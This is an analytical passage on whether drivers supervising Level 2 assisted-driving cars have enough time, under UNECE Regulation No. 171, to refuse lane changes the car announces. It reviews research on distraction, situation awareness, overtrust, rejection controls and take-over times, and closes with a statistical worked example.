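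### Attention under Level 2

Drivers look away in any car, but Mütze cites some evidence that they do it more when a Level 2 system is on. Carsten and colleagues (2012) found that drivers become more likely to do other things as automation takes over more of the driving. Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system active as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that drivers became more disengaged the longer they had used such a system. Their odds of having both hands off the wheel or handling a phone were higher than in manual driving. Mütze also cites Noble and colleagues (2021) and a 2022 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.

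The "almost twice as likely" figure doesn't measure how long drivers looked away, which a veto window depends on. Drivers may also switch the system on mainly on easy roads, where they might look away more even without it. This is less of a problem for Reagan and colleagues' finding that attention fell with use, because it isn't obvious why the roads would have become easier too.

These studies predate Regulation No. 171 and its eyes-on requests. The requests should eliminate the longest glances away, so the older results may overstate how often drivers now look away for ten seconds. The requests have less effect on glances of two or three seconds, which don't trigger them but can still take up most of the three-second warning.

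In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the area between a motorway and its exit at Mountain View, California, and crashed. American investigators blamed the system's limitations and the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied on Autopilot too much. The crash did not involve an announcement, but a driver so absorbed in his phone is unlikely to have read one.

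Mütze also describes a study with the opposite result. It found that Autopilot users didn't trust the system so much that it would compromise safety, and explained this by the system making mistakes often enough to keep them alert. He notes that the paper seems to have disappeared from official channels, and concludes that if drivers pay attention because the system keeps failing, they will pay less attention as it improves. UNECE similarly warns in its introduction that the better a system works, the less drivers supervise it over time.

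The same problem is likely to affect vetoes. A driver has good reason to look up at every chime if one announced lane change in five is a bad idea. If only one in a thousand is, she may go months without needing to refuse one and stop treating the chime as a reason to look up. A more reliable system would then need to give drivers longer to refuse, even though they would need to do so less often. Reagan and colleagues measured attention in general and didn't test this, but their results make it plausible.

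The people drafting the regulation have had more recent research to draw on, including three 2025 papers listed by UNECE from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The centre summarised its tests of Level 2 cars in April, presented a study of how effective driver monitoring systems are in May, and reported with the Commission on vehicle controllability and driver reactiveness in July. The task force also sent out a questionnaire that spring, and Finland, Germany, the UK and several organisations replied.

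When China asked in January 2026 whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys, the task force had some of both, although the meeting record doesn't show its chair citing them. That makes the drafters look less careless than their answer did. How far the research on reactiveness applies to vetoes depends on what the drivers were reacting to. A driver can see and feel a sudden swerve, but with an announced lane change she has only a signal to react to.

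In December 2025 the Joint Research Centre also proposed a rule for reporting system-initiated manoeuvres that happen while the driver is disengaged. The reports would show how often cars change lanes despite the safeguards. They would leave out cases where the driver looked up half a second before the manoeuvre, because that driver would count as engaged.

### Hands and thoughts

A driver can be distracted visually, by looking away; manually, by having her hands busy; or mentally, by thinking about something else. These distractions delay a veto in different ways, and using a phone often involves all three.

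Visual distraction delays noticing by the time left in the glance, as in the table above. A driver holding a cup of coffee may notice the announcement immediately but lose time afterwards, when she has to put the cup down to reach the control. The camera may not help here. UNECE counts a driver as disengaged when she has taken her hands off the wheel, so one with a hand on the wheel and a phone in the other would presumably still count as engaged. If both hands are off, the hands-on request is due after five seconds, or after ten if the system can confirm that she is watching the road. Until then, the ban on starting a manoeuvre protects her.

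Manual distraction will matter more under the 02 series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the countries applying the regulation adopted the amendments in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, they cover system-initiated manoeuvres while the car is not asking the driver to hold the wheel, so a driver may legitimately have both hands in her lap when the chime sounds.

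Mental distraction is the hardest kind to deal with. If the driver behind the lorry is on a hands-free call about a problem at work, she can keep her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, and so pass every test described so far. But she may still miss the announcement, or hear the chime and carry on talking. Since she never looks away, her delay can't be worked out from the length of a glance.

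UNECE defines disengagement broadly, as the system's judgement that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. But the system judges this mainly by checking the driver's hands and eyes, and UNECE admits that the system can't directly assess whether the driver is concentrating on the road. Mütze makes the same criticism of driver monitoring in general, and adds that people are poor at supervising automated systems for long periods, as the aviation industry has known for years.

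Cameras can have trouble telling even where a driver is looking. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft protocol from the European car safety rating programme, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver mainly turns her head, and in a "lizard" movement she mainly moves her eyes while her face stays forward. UNECE requires systems to track the eyes but lets them use head position when they temporarily can't. The system could then miss a driver who glances down at a phone in her lap while barely moving her head.

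A camera can pick up one indirect sign of mental distraction, a fixed gaze. In hands-off mode, the system must give an eyes-on request if the driver's gaze hasn't shifted for a significant time, presumably because someone lost in thought tends to stare ahead. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the May 2026 supplement would add changes in gaze direction to the general rules on detecting disengagement. This should catch some daydreaming drivers, but it will miss those whose eyes keep moving while they think about something else, and it may bother an attentive driver on a straight, empty road.

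The British review recommends monitoring based on physiological data, which might include heart rate. This could help to identify a driver who is drowsy or under strain, but it would not show whether she had noticed a particular announcement. If she says nothing after the chime, she may be content with the lane change or still thinking about her phone call, and the car will pull out in either case.

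## Understanding the traffic and deciding whether to object

A driver who brakes for an obstacle is usually looking straight at it and has little doubt about what to do. An announced lane change is harder to judge because the danger is more likely to be behind or beside the car. The driver following the lorry has to look in the left mirror and then turn her head to check the blind spot, the area beside the car that the mirrors don't show. She also has to judge how quickly the traffic in the left lane is catching up with her.

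A single glance in the mirror hardly shows how fast a vehicle is approaching. Suppose the driver is travelling at 100 km/h and a motorcycle is 50 metres behind her in the left lane. If the motorcycle is doing 110 km/h, it will take 18 seconds to draw level, but at 130 km/h it will take only six. At first it looks the same in the mirror in both cases. She has to keep watching until she can see how fast its image is growing, or look twice, and she can't watch the lorry at the same time.

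Refusing can take less time than this suggests. If the driver plans to leave at the next exit, she can reject the lane change without looking at the traffic. If she sees the motorcycle first, she can stop looking, because one good reason is enough to refuse. To agree knowingly, she has to check everything. The difference in time shrinks if the motorcycle is the last thing she checks. Most experiments on situation awareness measure how well people take in a whole scene, so they are a better guide to informed agreement than to refusal.

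### Reconstructing a traffic scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The viewer's car stayed in the middle lane at about 100 km/h, with four or six other cars around it. After each of 24 clips, viewers marked on a plan of the road where the other cars had been when the clip ended, and whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Because some traffic scenes are easier than others, the researchers also showed two groups clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times.

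Longer clips helped with everything, but not for equally long:

| What viewers had to judge | Clip length after which they stopped improving clearly |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether the cars were slower or faster | Still improving at 20 s |

Three seconds may therefore be enough for an attentive driver to see a car in the left lane, but not to judge how fast it is approaching.

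The 20 seconds probably overstate the time she needs for that. Every car in the clips was travelling within 9 km/h of the viewer's speed, which is a small difference to spot on a screen, and a motorcycle gaining at 30 km/h would stand out sooner. The viewers also had to judge every car, whereas a driver about to move left can ignore the right lane. People seem to prioritise this way. Gugerty (1997), whose method Lu and colleagues refined, found that people remembered the most hazardous cars best when there were many.

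Other features of the experiment made the task easier than real driving. The participants were aged 20 to 31, came from an engineering university and had no other task. They knew what the researchers would ask, and they could see all the mirrors without moving their heads. No car changed lanes or braked, and no clip ended with a car in the blind spot. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need.

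They also say that drivers can often safely ignore the cars behind them, since the cars ahead matter more for what they do next. That is reasonable for a driver who takes over the steering and stays in her lane. For a lane change, nearly the reverse is true, because she might force the cars behind her in the next lane to brake.

Eye tracking showed that two to four seconds into a clip, viewers looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. They glanced at the mirrors less often as time went on, and after seven seconds they looked mostly at the road. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that people first work out where the cars are and only then follow individual cars to judge their speed. A three-second warning would end during the first stage.

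The viewers who said they had too little time did not reliably do worse than the others, so a manufacturer can't settle the length of the veto window by asking drivers whether it feels long enough. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they had seen enough of a clip to feel safe taking over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and three seconds was the minimum.

A follow-up, *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, summarises earlier research as finding that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. That matches the result for counting cars but is shorter than the result for speed. Anyone who quotes seven seconds as the time needed to "understand the traffic" should say which part of the traffic they mean.

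### Drivers who had stopped watching

Researchers call a driver "out of the loop" if she is not monitoring the road. Merat and colleagues (2019) call her "on the loop" if she is monitoring it but not physically controlling the car, and they treat these as points on a scale. A supervising Level 2 driver should be at least on the loop. Many of the experiments on regaining awareness used drivers who were out of the loop, and who therefore started with less knowledge of the traffic than a supervising driver should have.

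Gold and colleagues (2013) timed such drivers in a simulator. Lu and colleagues report that the drivers took half a second on average to look up from what they were doing after a take-over request, and that their average mirror-scan time was about three seconds. If the researchers counted the mirror-scan time from the request too, a typical driver reached the mirrors about when a three-second veto window would close.

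The time drivers spend looking in their mirrors before ordinary lane changes is a different measure, because a driver who wants to overtake chooses her own moment and can spread her checks over as long as she likes before she signals. When the car announces the lane change, it sets the deadline. In that respect, the take-over experiment may be the closer comparison, even though its drivers had been looking elsewhere.

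Two other simulator studies tested whether drivers noticed latent hazards, places where a danger might emerge but hadn't yet. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) let the automation drive by itself, then returned control to the driver 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

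*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a study from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, compared warnings of four and six seconds. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those who had four seconds before resuming control looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards. Those who had six seconds looked at 47 per cent, which is still less than half.

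Judging a lane change is more like this task than like braking, because the driver has to look for something that may not be there. But unlike an attentive Level 2 driver, a driver who has been playing on a tablet has no recent picture of the road to build on.

On real roads, attention can take longer to recover. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) studied 30 Volvo employees on a ring road in Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it. The participants could use their phones or read until they received a request to take over within six seconds.

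Before the requests, drivers looked at the road ahead 41 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when they drove themselves. One second after a request, only 8 per cent of their gaze was on the road. Most had turned to the instrument panel, which showed a message and a shrinking bar for the time left. Their attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. This pattern did not change significantly over four requests in about an hour.

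Those 15 seconds are not a suitable minimum for a veto. Pipkorn and colleagues measured how much drivers looked at the road ahead and counted mirror glances separately, so carefully checking the left mirror would have lowered a driver's score. Participants also had another reason to look at the panel, which displayed their progress while they held down the two buttons required.

If the car announces a lane change on the panel, the driver will probably look first at the message and not at the traffic she has to judge. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a head-up display, which projects the message into the driver's view of the road, but caution that she may still focus on the message and miss what is behind it. For a lane change, a light in or beside the relevant mirror might be better, since it would draw her eyes to the place she needs to check.

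Pipkorn and colleagues also describe a simulator study in which Merat and colleagues (2014) required drivers to watch the road during automation. When the take-over request came at a fixed interval, about 70 per cent of drivers' gaze was on the road five seconds later. When it came because they had looked away for ten seconds, the figure was 58 per cent, and it rose to 80 per cent only after 15 to 20 seconds. A driver who has been supervising properly can thus be nearly ready while an inattentive one still needs more time.

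Supervising drivers don't always have that head start. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, they can lose situation awareness unintentionally because the mind wanders during monotonous tasks. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that people felt sleepier while supervising a car than while driving one, and reacted more slowly in a test afterwards, though music reduced many of these effects. A sleepy or inattentive driver can have her eyes on the road and still need several seconds to work out what is in the left lane.

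### Seeing a hazard and leaving it to the car

Drivers who understand the traffic may still not object. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable car for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Of the 76 drivers in two of the experiments, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, even though they had received instructions about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

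*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. The drivers travelled at up to 70 km/h. They could briefly see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before they would reach it, then the vehicle in front hid it until about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that they would have to intervene for things such as objects in the lane.

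Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 did not, but this made no difference to how they responded. Afterwards, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Only drivers with high trust crashed, and some of them never touched the wheel. Among those who crashed, 95 per cent had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent either saw no need to act themselves or realised it too late.

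The drivers gave these explanations after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may be inclined to say she trusted the car. But the high-trust drivers also responded later or not at all, and the researchers measured this from video rather than relying on the drivers' accounts. Misplaced trust is therefore a plausible cause, though the experiment didn't assign drivers to different levels of trust.

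The drivers had about three seconds to see the object again, decide and steer or brake, and most avoided it. This is evidence for a three-second veto window when an attentive driver faces an obvious danger. She would also have a chime to alert her, which these drivers did not. However, the object was directly ahead, where they were already looking, and a motorcycle in a mirror is easier to miss. An announcement could even increase misplaced trust, because a driver may assume that the system has already found the left lane clear.

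More time might have helped the drivers who crashed after realising too late that they had to act. But a longer veto window would only delay the manoeuvre for a driver who thinks the car is handling the situation, because she has no reason to use the extra seconds.

Such drivers may show signs earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019), who examined where the drivers had looked during the half hour before the object appeared. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road. Drivers with an unusually fixed gaze or slow responses to reminders were also at higher risk. A driver monitoring system might therefore identify these drivers better from their behaviour over the previous half hour than from whether they are looking at the road when the chime sounds.

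The problem extends beyond one car and one group of Volvo researchers. Mütze quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as concluding that drivers who trust hands-free systems too much may not intervene even when they see a hazard forming. The Institute also cites a 2022 study of these systems.

### What silence can mean

If the driver behind the lorry does nothing after the chime, there are at least four possible reasons:

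- She has checked the traffic and is happy to overtake.
- She hasn't checked, because she trusts the car to have done so.
- She is still trying to decide.
- She hasn't noticed the announcement.

Only the first is consent in the usual sense. A camera can tell some of these cases apart. If the driver has looked in the left mirror, she has probably noticed the announcement, but she could as easily be undecided as content. If she hasn't looked, she may be trusting or unaware, and the camera can't tell which. A longer window helps the undecided driver and perhaps the one who hasn't noticed, but not the one who trusts the car too much.

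The undecided driver gets the worst deal, because refusing is usually the better choice when in doubt. A needless refusal costs her some time behind a lorry, while a bad lane change could cause a crash. She does best to refuse when the chance that the lane change is bad exceeds

cost of a needless refusal ÷ (cost of a needless refusal + cost of a bad lane change)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad lane change is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. The driver should then refuse if she thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong. But if she is still deciding when time runs out, the system carries on as though she had agreed.

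The case for treating silence as agreement relies on the car's sensors. They have already checked the lane, so the chance of a bad lane change may be well under 1 per cent even when the driver hasn't made up her mind. A car that cancelled the lane change every time its driver hesitated would also often be stuck behind slow lorries. But the driver's judgement is supposed to catch what the sensors miss, and this argument doesn't rely on it.

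Silence also makes it hard to tell from ordinary use whether a window is long enough. Suppose a system announces 1,000 lane changes, of which drivers ought to refuse ten. They refuse six, miss four and let the other 990 go ahead. The veto failed in four of the ten cases that mattered, but the manufacturer's records show 994 silences, and in 990 of them (99.6 per cent) nothing was wrong, so drivers seem to agree with the system nearly every time. A low refusal rate can mean that the system is very good, that drivers have stopped checking or that they can't answer in time.

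To tell these apart, researchers would have to announce some lane changes that drivers should refuse, count how many the drivers stop, and ask them what they had seen. Without those answers, researchers could mistake a lucky refusal for an informed one, or assume that a driver who understood the risk and accepted it had run out of time.

### Whether attentive drivers see the lane change coming

A defender of the three-second window can reply that an attentive driver already knows something about the traffic when the chime sounds. She can see that her car is closing on a slow lorry and guess that it will overtake. She may already have checked the mirror, so the announcement only confirms what she expected, and three seconds is plenty.

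Some drivers do behave like this. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. They kept scanning the mirrors and neighbouring lanes, and took over without a request 43 times. But these assessors train driving examiners. The researchers had also asked them to monitor the system and think aloud, which would keep almost anyone attentive.

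In the survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, ordinary drivers also reported monitoring their car's performance most of the time. The survey contrasts this with studies and videos of people misusing Tesla's Autopilot. Drivers may not know, or may not want to admit, how often they look away.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. In a simulator, 48 regular drivers travelled along an urban road at 30 mph, sometimes driving by hand and sometimes supervising a Level 2 system with their hands off the wheel. The researchers had told them that the system could not detect hazards, so the drivers had little reason to leave the response to the car.

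When a pedestrian stepped out or an oncoming car turned across their path, the supervising drivers looked at the hazard about as early as they did when driving by hand. But they braked or steered later. The times below are averages, counted from the moment the hazard materialised:

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
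| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Some of this delay must be physical, since the drivers' hands and feet were not on the controls. But that can't easily explain why, when the pedestrians stopped at the kerb, supervising drivers were much less likely to react at all than when driving by hand, even though they had looked at the pedestrian on the left about half a second earlier. They seem to have waited to see whether the pedestrian would become a problem.

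The drivers had some reason to wait. The pedestrians did stop, and braking would have switched off the automation, which Lee and colleagues had asked the drivers to keep on as much as possible. A veto leaves the automation on, so drivers may be more willing to veto than to brake. But a veto has to come early, while the car is still in its lane and the motorcycle is some way back, so a driver who waits until the danger is certain will often be too late.

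Attentive drivers using Level 2 automation can spot a hazard as soon as manual drivers do, so not every veto needs the full time for rebuilding situation awareness. But if they also take 0.6 to 1.1 seconds longer to act, they could lose a fifth to just over a third of a three-second window, even when they are looking in the right place.

How well drivers can anticipate a lane change also depends on the reason for it. Most drivers could predict that a car stuck behind a lorry will overtake. Lane changes are harder to foresee when the car makes them to follow the navigation route two kilometres before a junction, or to keep up with the flow of traffic when nothing is in the way. In those cases, the driver may learn of the manoeuvre only from the announcement and have to check the mirror, blind spot and closing speeds afterwards.

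## Carrying out the rejection and the total time needed

After deciding to stay behind the lorry, the driver still has to do something the car recognises as a refusal. UNECE requires an "easily accessible" way to reject an announced manoeuvre, but its general rules on system-initiated manoeuvres leave the choice of control to the manufacturer.

### What each control does

A button on the steering wheel is probably the simplest control for rejecting a manoeuvre. Pressing it doesn't disturb the car's path or speed, and a driver who is holding the wheel can reach it with her thumb. But she has to remember which button it is, perhaps months after she last needed it. UNECE wants drivers to be able to tell the system's controls apart, for example by shape or colour, but it doesn't prohibit controls with several functions, so a manufacturer could use one button to reject lane changes at some times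 and to set the following distance at others.

Drivers already associate the indicator stalk with changing lanes, and in cars that change lanes on command, switching off the indicator cancels the manoeuvre. But if the car has switched on the left indicator by itself, the stalk may still be in its middle position, so the driver can't cancel by pushing it back to the middle. She would have to push it to the right, as though she wanted to move that way. If she had to confirm lane changes with the stalk in her previous car, she may also remember a push to the left as accepting the manoeuvre.

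A driver can override the car's steering by turning the wheel, and UNECE limits the force this may take to 50 newtons, the same limit as in Regulation No. 79. This is a maximum, so it doesn't show how little force is enough. Manufacturers may let drivers make small corrections, such as steering round a pothole, without ending the assistance. Before the car starts to move sideways, the driver has no movement to resist, so to reject the lane change with the wheel, she has to steer towards the right-hand edge of her lane. If she does this gently, the system might treat it as a small correction and change lanes anyway.

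Braking is a natural reaction to danger but an unreliable way to reject a manoeuvre. A driver who brakes harder than the system does suspends its control of the speed. UNECE's definition of an override includes braking, but its rule that an override ends a manoeuvre in progress appears among the paragraphs on steering, so a manufacturer could argue that braking slows the car without cancelling the lane change. Braking could then be worse than doing nothing, because a slower car pulling out in front of the motorcycle gives the rider less time to react. After light braking, which UNECE defines as losing no more than 30 km/h within two seconds, the system may also resume controlling the speed without the driver's confirmation.

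The driver can also switch the whole system off, which UNECE requires to be possible at any time. This clearly rejects the manoeuvre, but the car must not then switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so she also has to take over the driving from that moment.

After a rejection, the system must not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. This prevents repeated announcements from wearing the driver down, provided that the manufacturer interprets "circumstances" sensibly. If the motorcycle passes and leaves the lane clear, circumstances have arguably changed and a new announcement is reasonable. But if the driver refused because her exit is near, the motorcycle was irrelevant to her decision. The car cannot detect her reason for pressing the button, so it may announce the lane change again as soon as the left lane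 is clear.

### Wheel, pedals and button in a simulator

Karimi, Hazoor and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of take-over control mechanisms on merging operations of conditionally automated vehicles*, compared three ways of taking back control. Thirty drivers aged 23 to 38 each drove the same simulated route three times. A Level 3 system drove them along a slip road with their hands and feet off the controls. Five seconds before the start of the lane for joining the motorway, it asked them to take over. They did so by turning the wheel on one drive, pressing a pedal on another and pressing a button on the wheel on the other, and then merged by hand.

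The researchers measured the merge itself, from when the driver reached the joining lane. These are the averages:

| | Button | Pedals | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cross into the motorway lane | 1.98 s | 2.10 s | 2.25 s |
| Standard deviation of that time | 0.60 s | 0.64 s | 1.01 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.46 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |
| Largest steering angle | 4.3° | 4.1° | 5.4° |
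| Speed while merging | 77.7 km/h | 78.6 km/h | 76.7 km/h |

In the statistical model, drivers who had used the button crossed about 15 per cent faster than those who had used the wheel. The difference in crossing time between pedals and wheel could have been due to chance, but drivers steered more sharply and merged more slowly after using the wheel than after using the pedals.

Karimi and colleagues suggest that steering takes more mental effort, though they didn't measure it. They also mention another analysis in which drivers using the wheel took the longest to take over after the request. Those drivers had less time left before the joining lane, which could by itself explain their rougher merges.

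This is weak evidence about vetoes, because all the drivers had to resume driving, none could refuse anything, and the road they joined was empty. Still, it gives a manufacturer some reason to prefer a button, since a driver who turns a wheel must also choose a direction and an amount. Karimi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2019), in which drivers could use either the pedals or the wheel, and those who chose the wheel reacted more slowly. But those drivers may have picked the wheel in situations that were harder to judge.

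### Hands off the wheel

A driver with her hands in her lap has to reach the control before she can reject the manoeuvre. The closest official figure is UNECE's minimum of one second for taking hold of the wheel after a direct control alert. Once the 02 series allows announced lane changes in hands-off driving, that second would be a third of a three-second warning.

Experimental results differ on whether drivers lose that much time. Having their hands off the wheel may explain some of the 0.6-to-1.1-second delay among the supervising drivers in Lee and colleagues' study, but it made no difference in Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track experiment.

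One possible explanation is that people can move their hands while they look. Reaching for the wheel adds almost no time if the driver starts when she hears the chime and checks the mirror while reaching, but it adds its full duration if she waits until she has decided. Drivers could learn to put their hands back on the wheel at every chime, although they may give up the habit if nearly every lane change is fine.

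### Objecting after the car has begun to move

If the car is already drifting towards the line when the driver objects, she needs to do so some time before the tyre reaches it, because the car can't stop moving sideways at once.

In the earlier example, the tyre has one metre to travel before it crosses the far edge of the line, and the car accelerates sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared. If the refusal takes effect after *t* seconds of drifting, the car has moved ½ × acceleration × *t*². If it then slows its sideways movement at the same rate, it covers that distance again before it stops. The total is acceleration × *t*², and the car stays in its lane only if

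*t* ≤ √(distance ÷ acceleration)

which here is √(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1.4 seconds. The whole drift would take 2.0 seconds, so an objection in the last 0.6 seconds comes too late to keep the tyre from crossing. At any other acceleration the driver loses the same share of the drift, about 29 per cent. A car that corrects its path three times as hard could still stop if the objection took effect after 1.7 seconds, but the driver and passengers would feel it.

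If a manufacturer measures the veto window up to the line, the window therefore includes some time when a veto no longer does what the driver expects. Any delay between the driver pressing the button and the system registering the press has the same effect.

Once the car is crossing the line, the driver can only override the system. The system must end the manoeuvre if she steers against it, but not if her steering supports the lane change or only corrects it slightly. The override paragraph doesn't specify which lane the car should finish in. UNECE requires the car to remain controllable when the system cancels a manoeuvre, allowing for the driver's reaction time. The UNECE text from 2024 listed system failures, system boundaries and switching off among the events a driver must be able to control. The 01 series added cancelled manoeuvres, presumably because abandoning a lane change halfway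 can surprise the driver as much as starting one.

Finishing the manoeuvre may be safer than rejecting it late if the car is mostly in the left lane and another driver has closed up behind the lorry.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Most of the measured response times come from take-over experiments, and they vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to resume control without a time limit. Madigan, Louw and Merat, in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, report that these drivers took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds, a 13-fold difference, and that they took significantly longer when they had been doing another task. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, cite the same study for a similar minimum of about two seconds but a maximum of over 40 seconds.

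These drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in a meta-analysis. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, Zhang's team found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they weren't holding a device, and when the car added a sound or vibration to a visual request. All three factors probably affect how quickly drivers veto a manoeuvre too. A chime for a routine lane change doesn't suggest urgency, and if it did, drivers would soon find it irritating.

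Mostafavi and colleagues cite Gong and colleagues (2023) as showing that urgency and complex traffic greatly increase the time needed for a safe take-over. This finding and the previous one seem to conflict, but they can both be true because drivers grab the wheel sooner in an emergency and also need longer before they are driving safely. A minimum time based on when drivers grab the wheel will therefore be shorter than one based on when they are driving safely.

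The choice of measure matters just as much in the experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013). A three-second window seems generous compared with the half-second average for looking up, but the average of about three seconds for scanning the mirrors leaves almost no time to decide and act.

Simulators may also exaggerate response times. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Eriksson and colleagues (2017) in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. They also cite two later on-road studies, by Dillmann and colleagues (2023) and Rydström and colleagues (2023), in which drivers became faster over several rides. Practice should help with vetoes as well, but a driver who refuses a lane change twice a year gets far less of it than one who takes over on every journey.

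Madigan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which is closer to the lorry case. In a simulator, 29 drivers aged 21 to 60 travelled along a motorway at 70 mph. Occasionally a vehicle doing 50 mph moved into their lane about 180 metres ahead, and they had to overtake it. They did this in three ways: driving by hand, taking over from a Level 2 system, and using the indicator lever to tell a more automated car to change lanes. The researchers timed how long drivers took to indicate after the slow vehicle appeared.

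| How the driver overtook | Average time to indicate |
|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 6.0 s |
| Taking over from a Level 2 system | 7.1 s |
| Telling the car to change lanes | 5.9 s |

Drivers were still 10 or 11 seconds from reaching the slow vehicle when they indicated, so they could have decided sooner, and the averages don't show how much time anyone needs. The difference between the averages is more useful. Having to take over added about 1.1 seconds, whereas giving the car an order with the lever added nothing compared with driving by hand. Madigan and colleagues think the drivers may have used the extra second to check the system and the traffic. A driver who rejects a lane change also gives the car an order without taking over, so she may not need that second.

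### From take-over times to veto times

Madigan and colleagues' result supports the view that take-over times overstate how long drivers need to veto a manoeuvre, because vetoing involves less work than taking over and a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road.

But researchers often measure only the time until the driver's first action, which may not reflect a judgement about the traffic. A driver who hears a warning can grab the wheel before she knows what is wrong. Mostafavi and colleagues use an average reaction time of 0.67 seconds, based on a 1971 study of braking. A driver could press a veto button that quickly only if she rejected the manoeuvre without looking at the traffic first.

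Drivers' handling of the car after a take-over also suggests that they first touch the controls before they have finished assessing the traffic. In Madigan and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had just taken over kept their lane and speed less steadily than when they had been driving throughout, even though nothing was urgent. Karimi and colleagues cite a study by Roche and colleagues (2022) in which drivers braked and steered more abruptly than necessary when they took over for a critical lane change. Drivers who had finished their assessment first would presumably have driven more smoothly.

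The professional assessors in the Dutch traffic jams received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests and responded by pressing two buttons on the wheel. In an early version of their paper, Bazilinskyy and colleagues described the take-over as "an immediate, reflexive response". The published version drops that theme and has one about the need to assess the surroundings immediately. Both times, the researchers used a language model to sort the assessors' comments into themes, so neither label is strong evidence. The two descriptions may fit different moments, since an assessor could press the buttons first and look around straight afterwards.

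A driver can likewise veto a lane change at once and check the mirror afterwards. A short window is enough for this, and the worst likely result is a few more minutes behind the lorry. But if she refuses every lane change by reflex, the system is no use to her, and she would probably switch it off. To refuse only the bad ones, she needs enough time to judge the lane change as well as press the button.

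### A worked example

The times in this example are an illustration. No experiment described above measured the full distribution of veto times.

Suppose the total time to refuse follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. This distribution is commonly used for response times because it allows a long tail of slow responses but no times below zero. If the median is 2.2 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.4, about two-thirds of drivers need between 1.5 and 3.3 seconds.

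To find how many miss a three-second window, work out how far three seconds lies above the median on the bell curve:

ln(3 ÷ 2.2) ÷ 0.4 = 0.78

About 78 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, so 22 per cent of drivers are too late. (The matching 0.78 and 78 per cent are a coincidence.) For only 5 per cent to be too late, the window must last

2.2 × e^(1.645 × 0.4) ≈ 4.25 seconds

where 1.645 marks the 95th percentile of a bell curve.

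Both inputs are uncertain. The table gives the share of drivers who miss a three-second window, followed by the window that 95 per cent of them would meet:

| Median time | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 s | 4%; 2.9 s | 10%; 3.5 s | 15%; 4.1 s |
| 2.2 s | 15%; 3.6 s | 22%; 4.2 s | 27%; 5.0 s |
| 2.6 s | 32%; 4.3 s | 36%; 5.0 s | 39%; 5.9 s |

Three seconds is enough for 95 per cent of drivers only if they are quick and their times vary little. Increasing the median time by 0.4 seconds can more than double the share of drivers who need longer than three seconds, so a manufacturer that relies on the wrong kind of experiment could badly misjudge that share.

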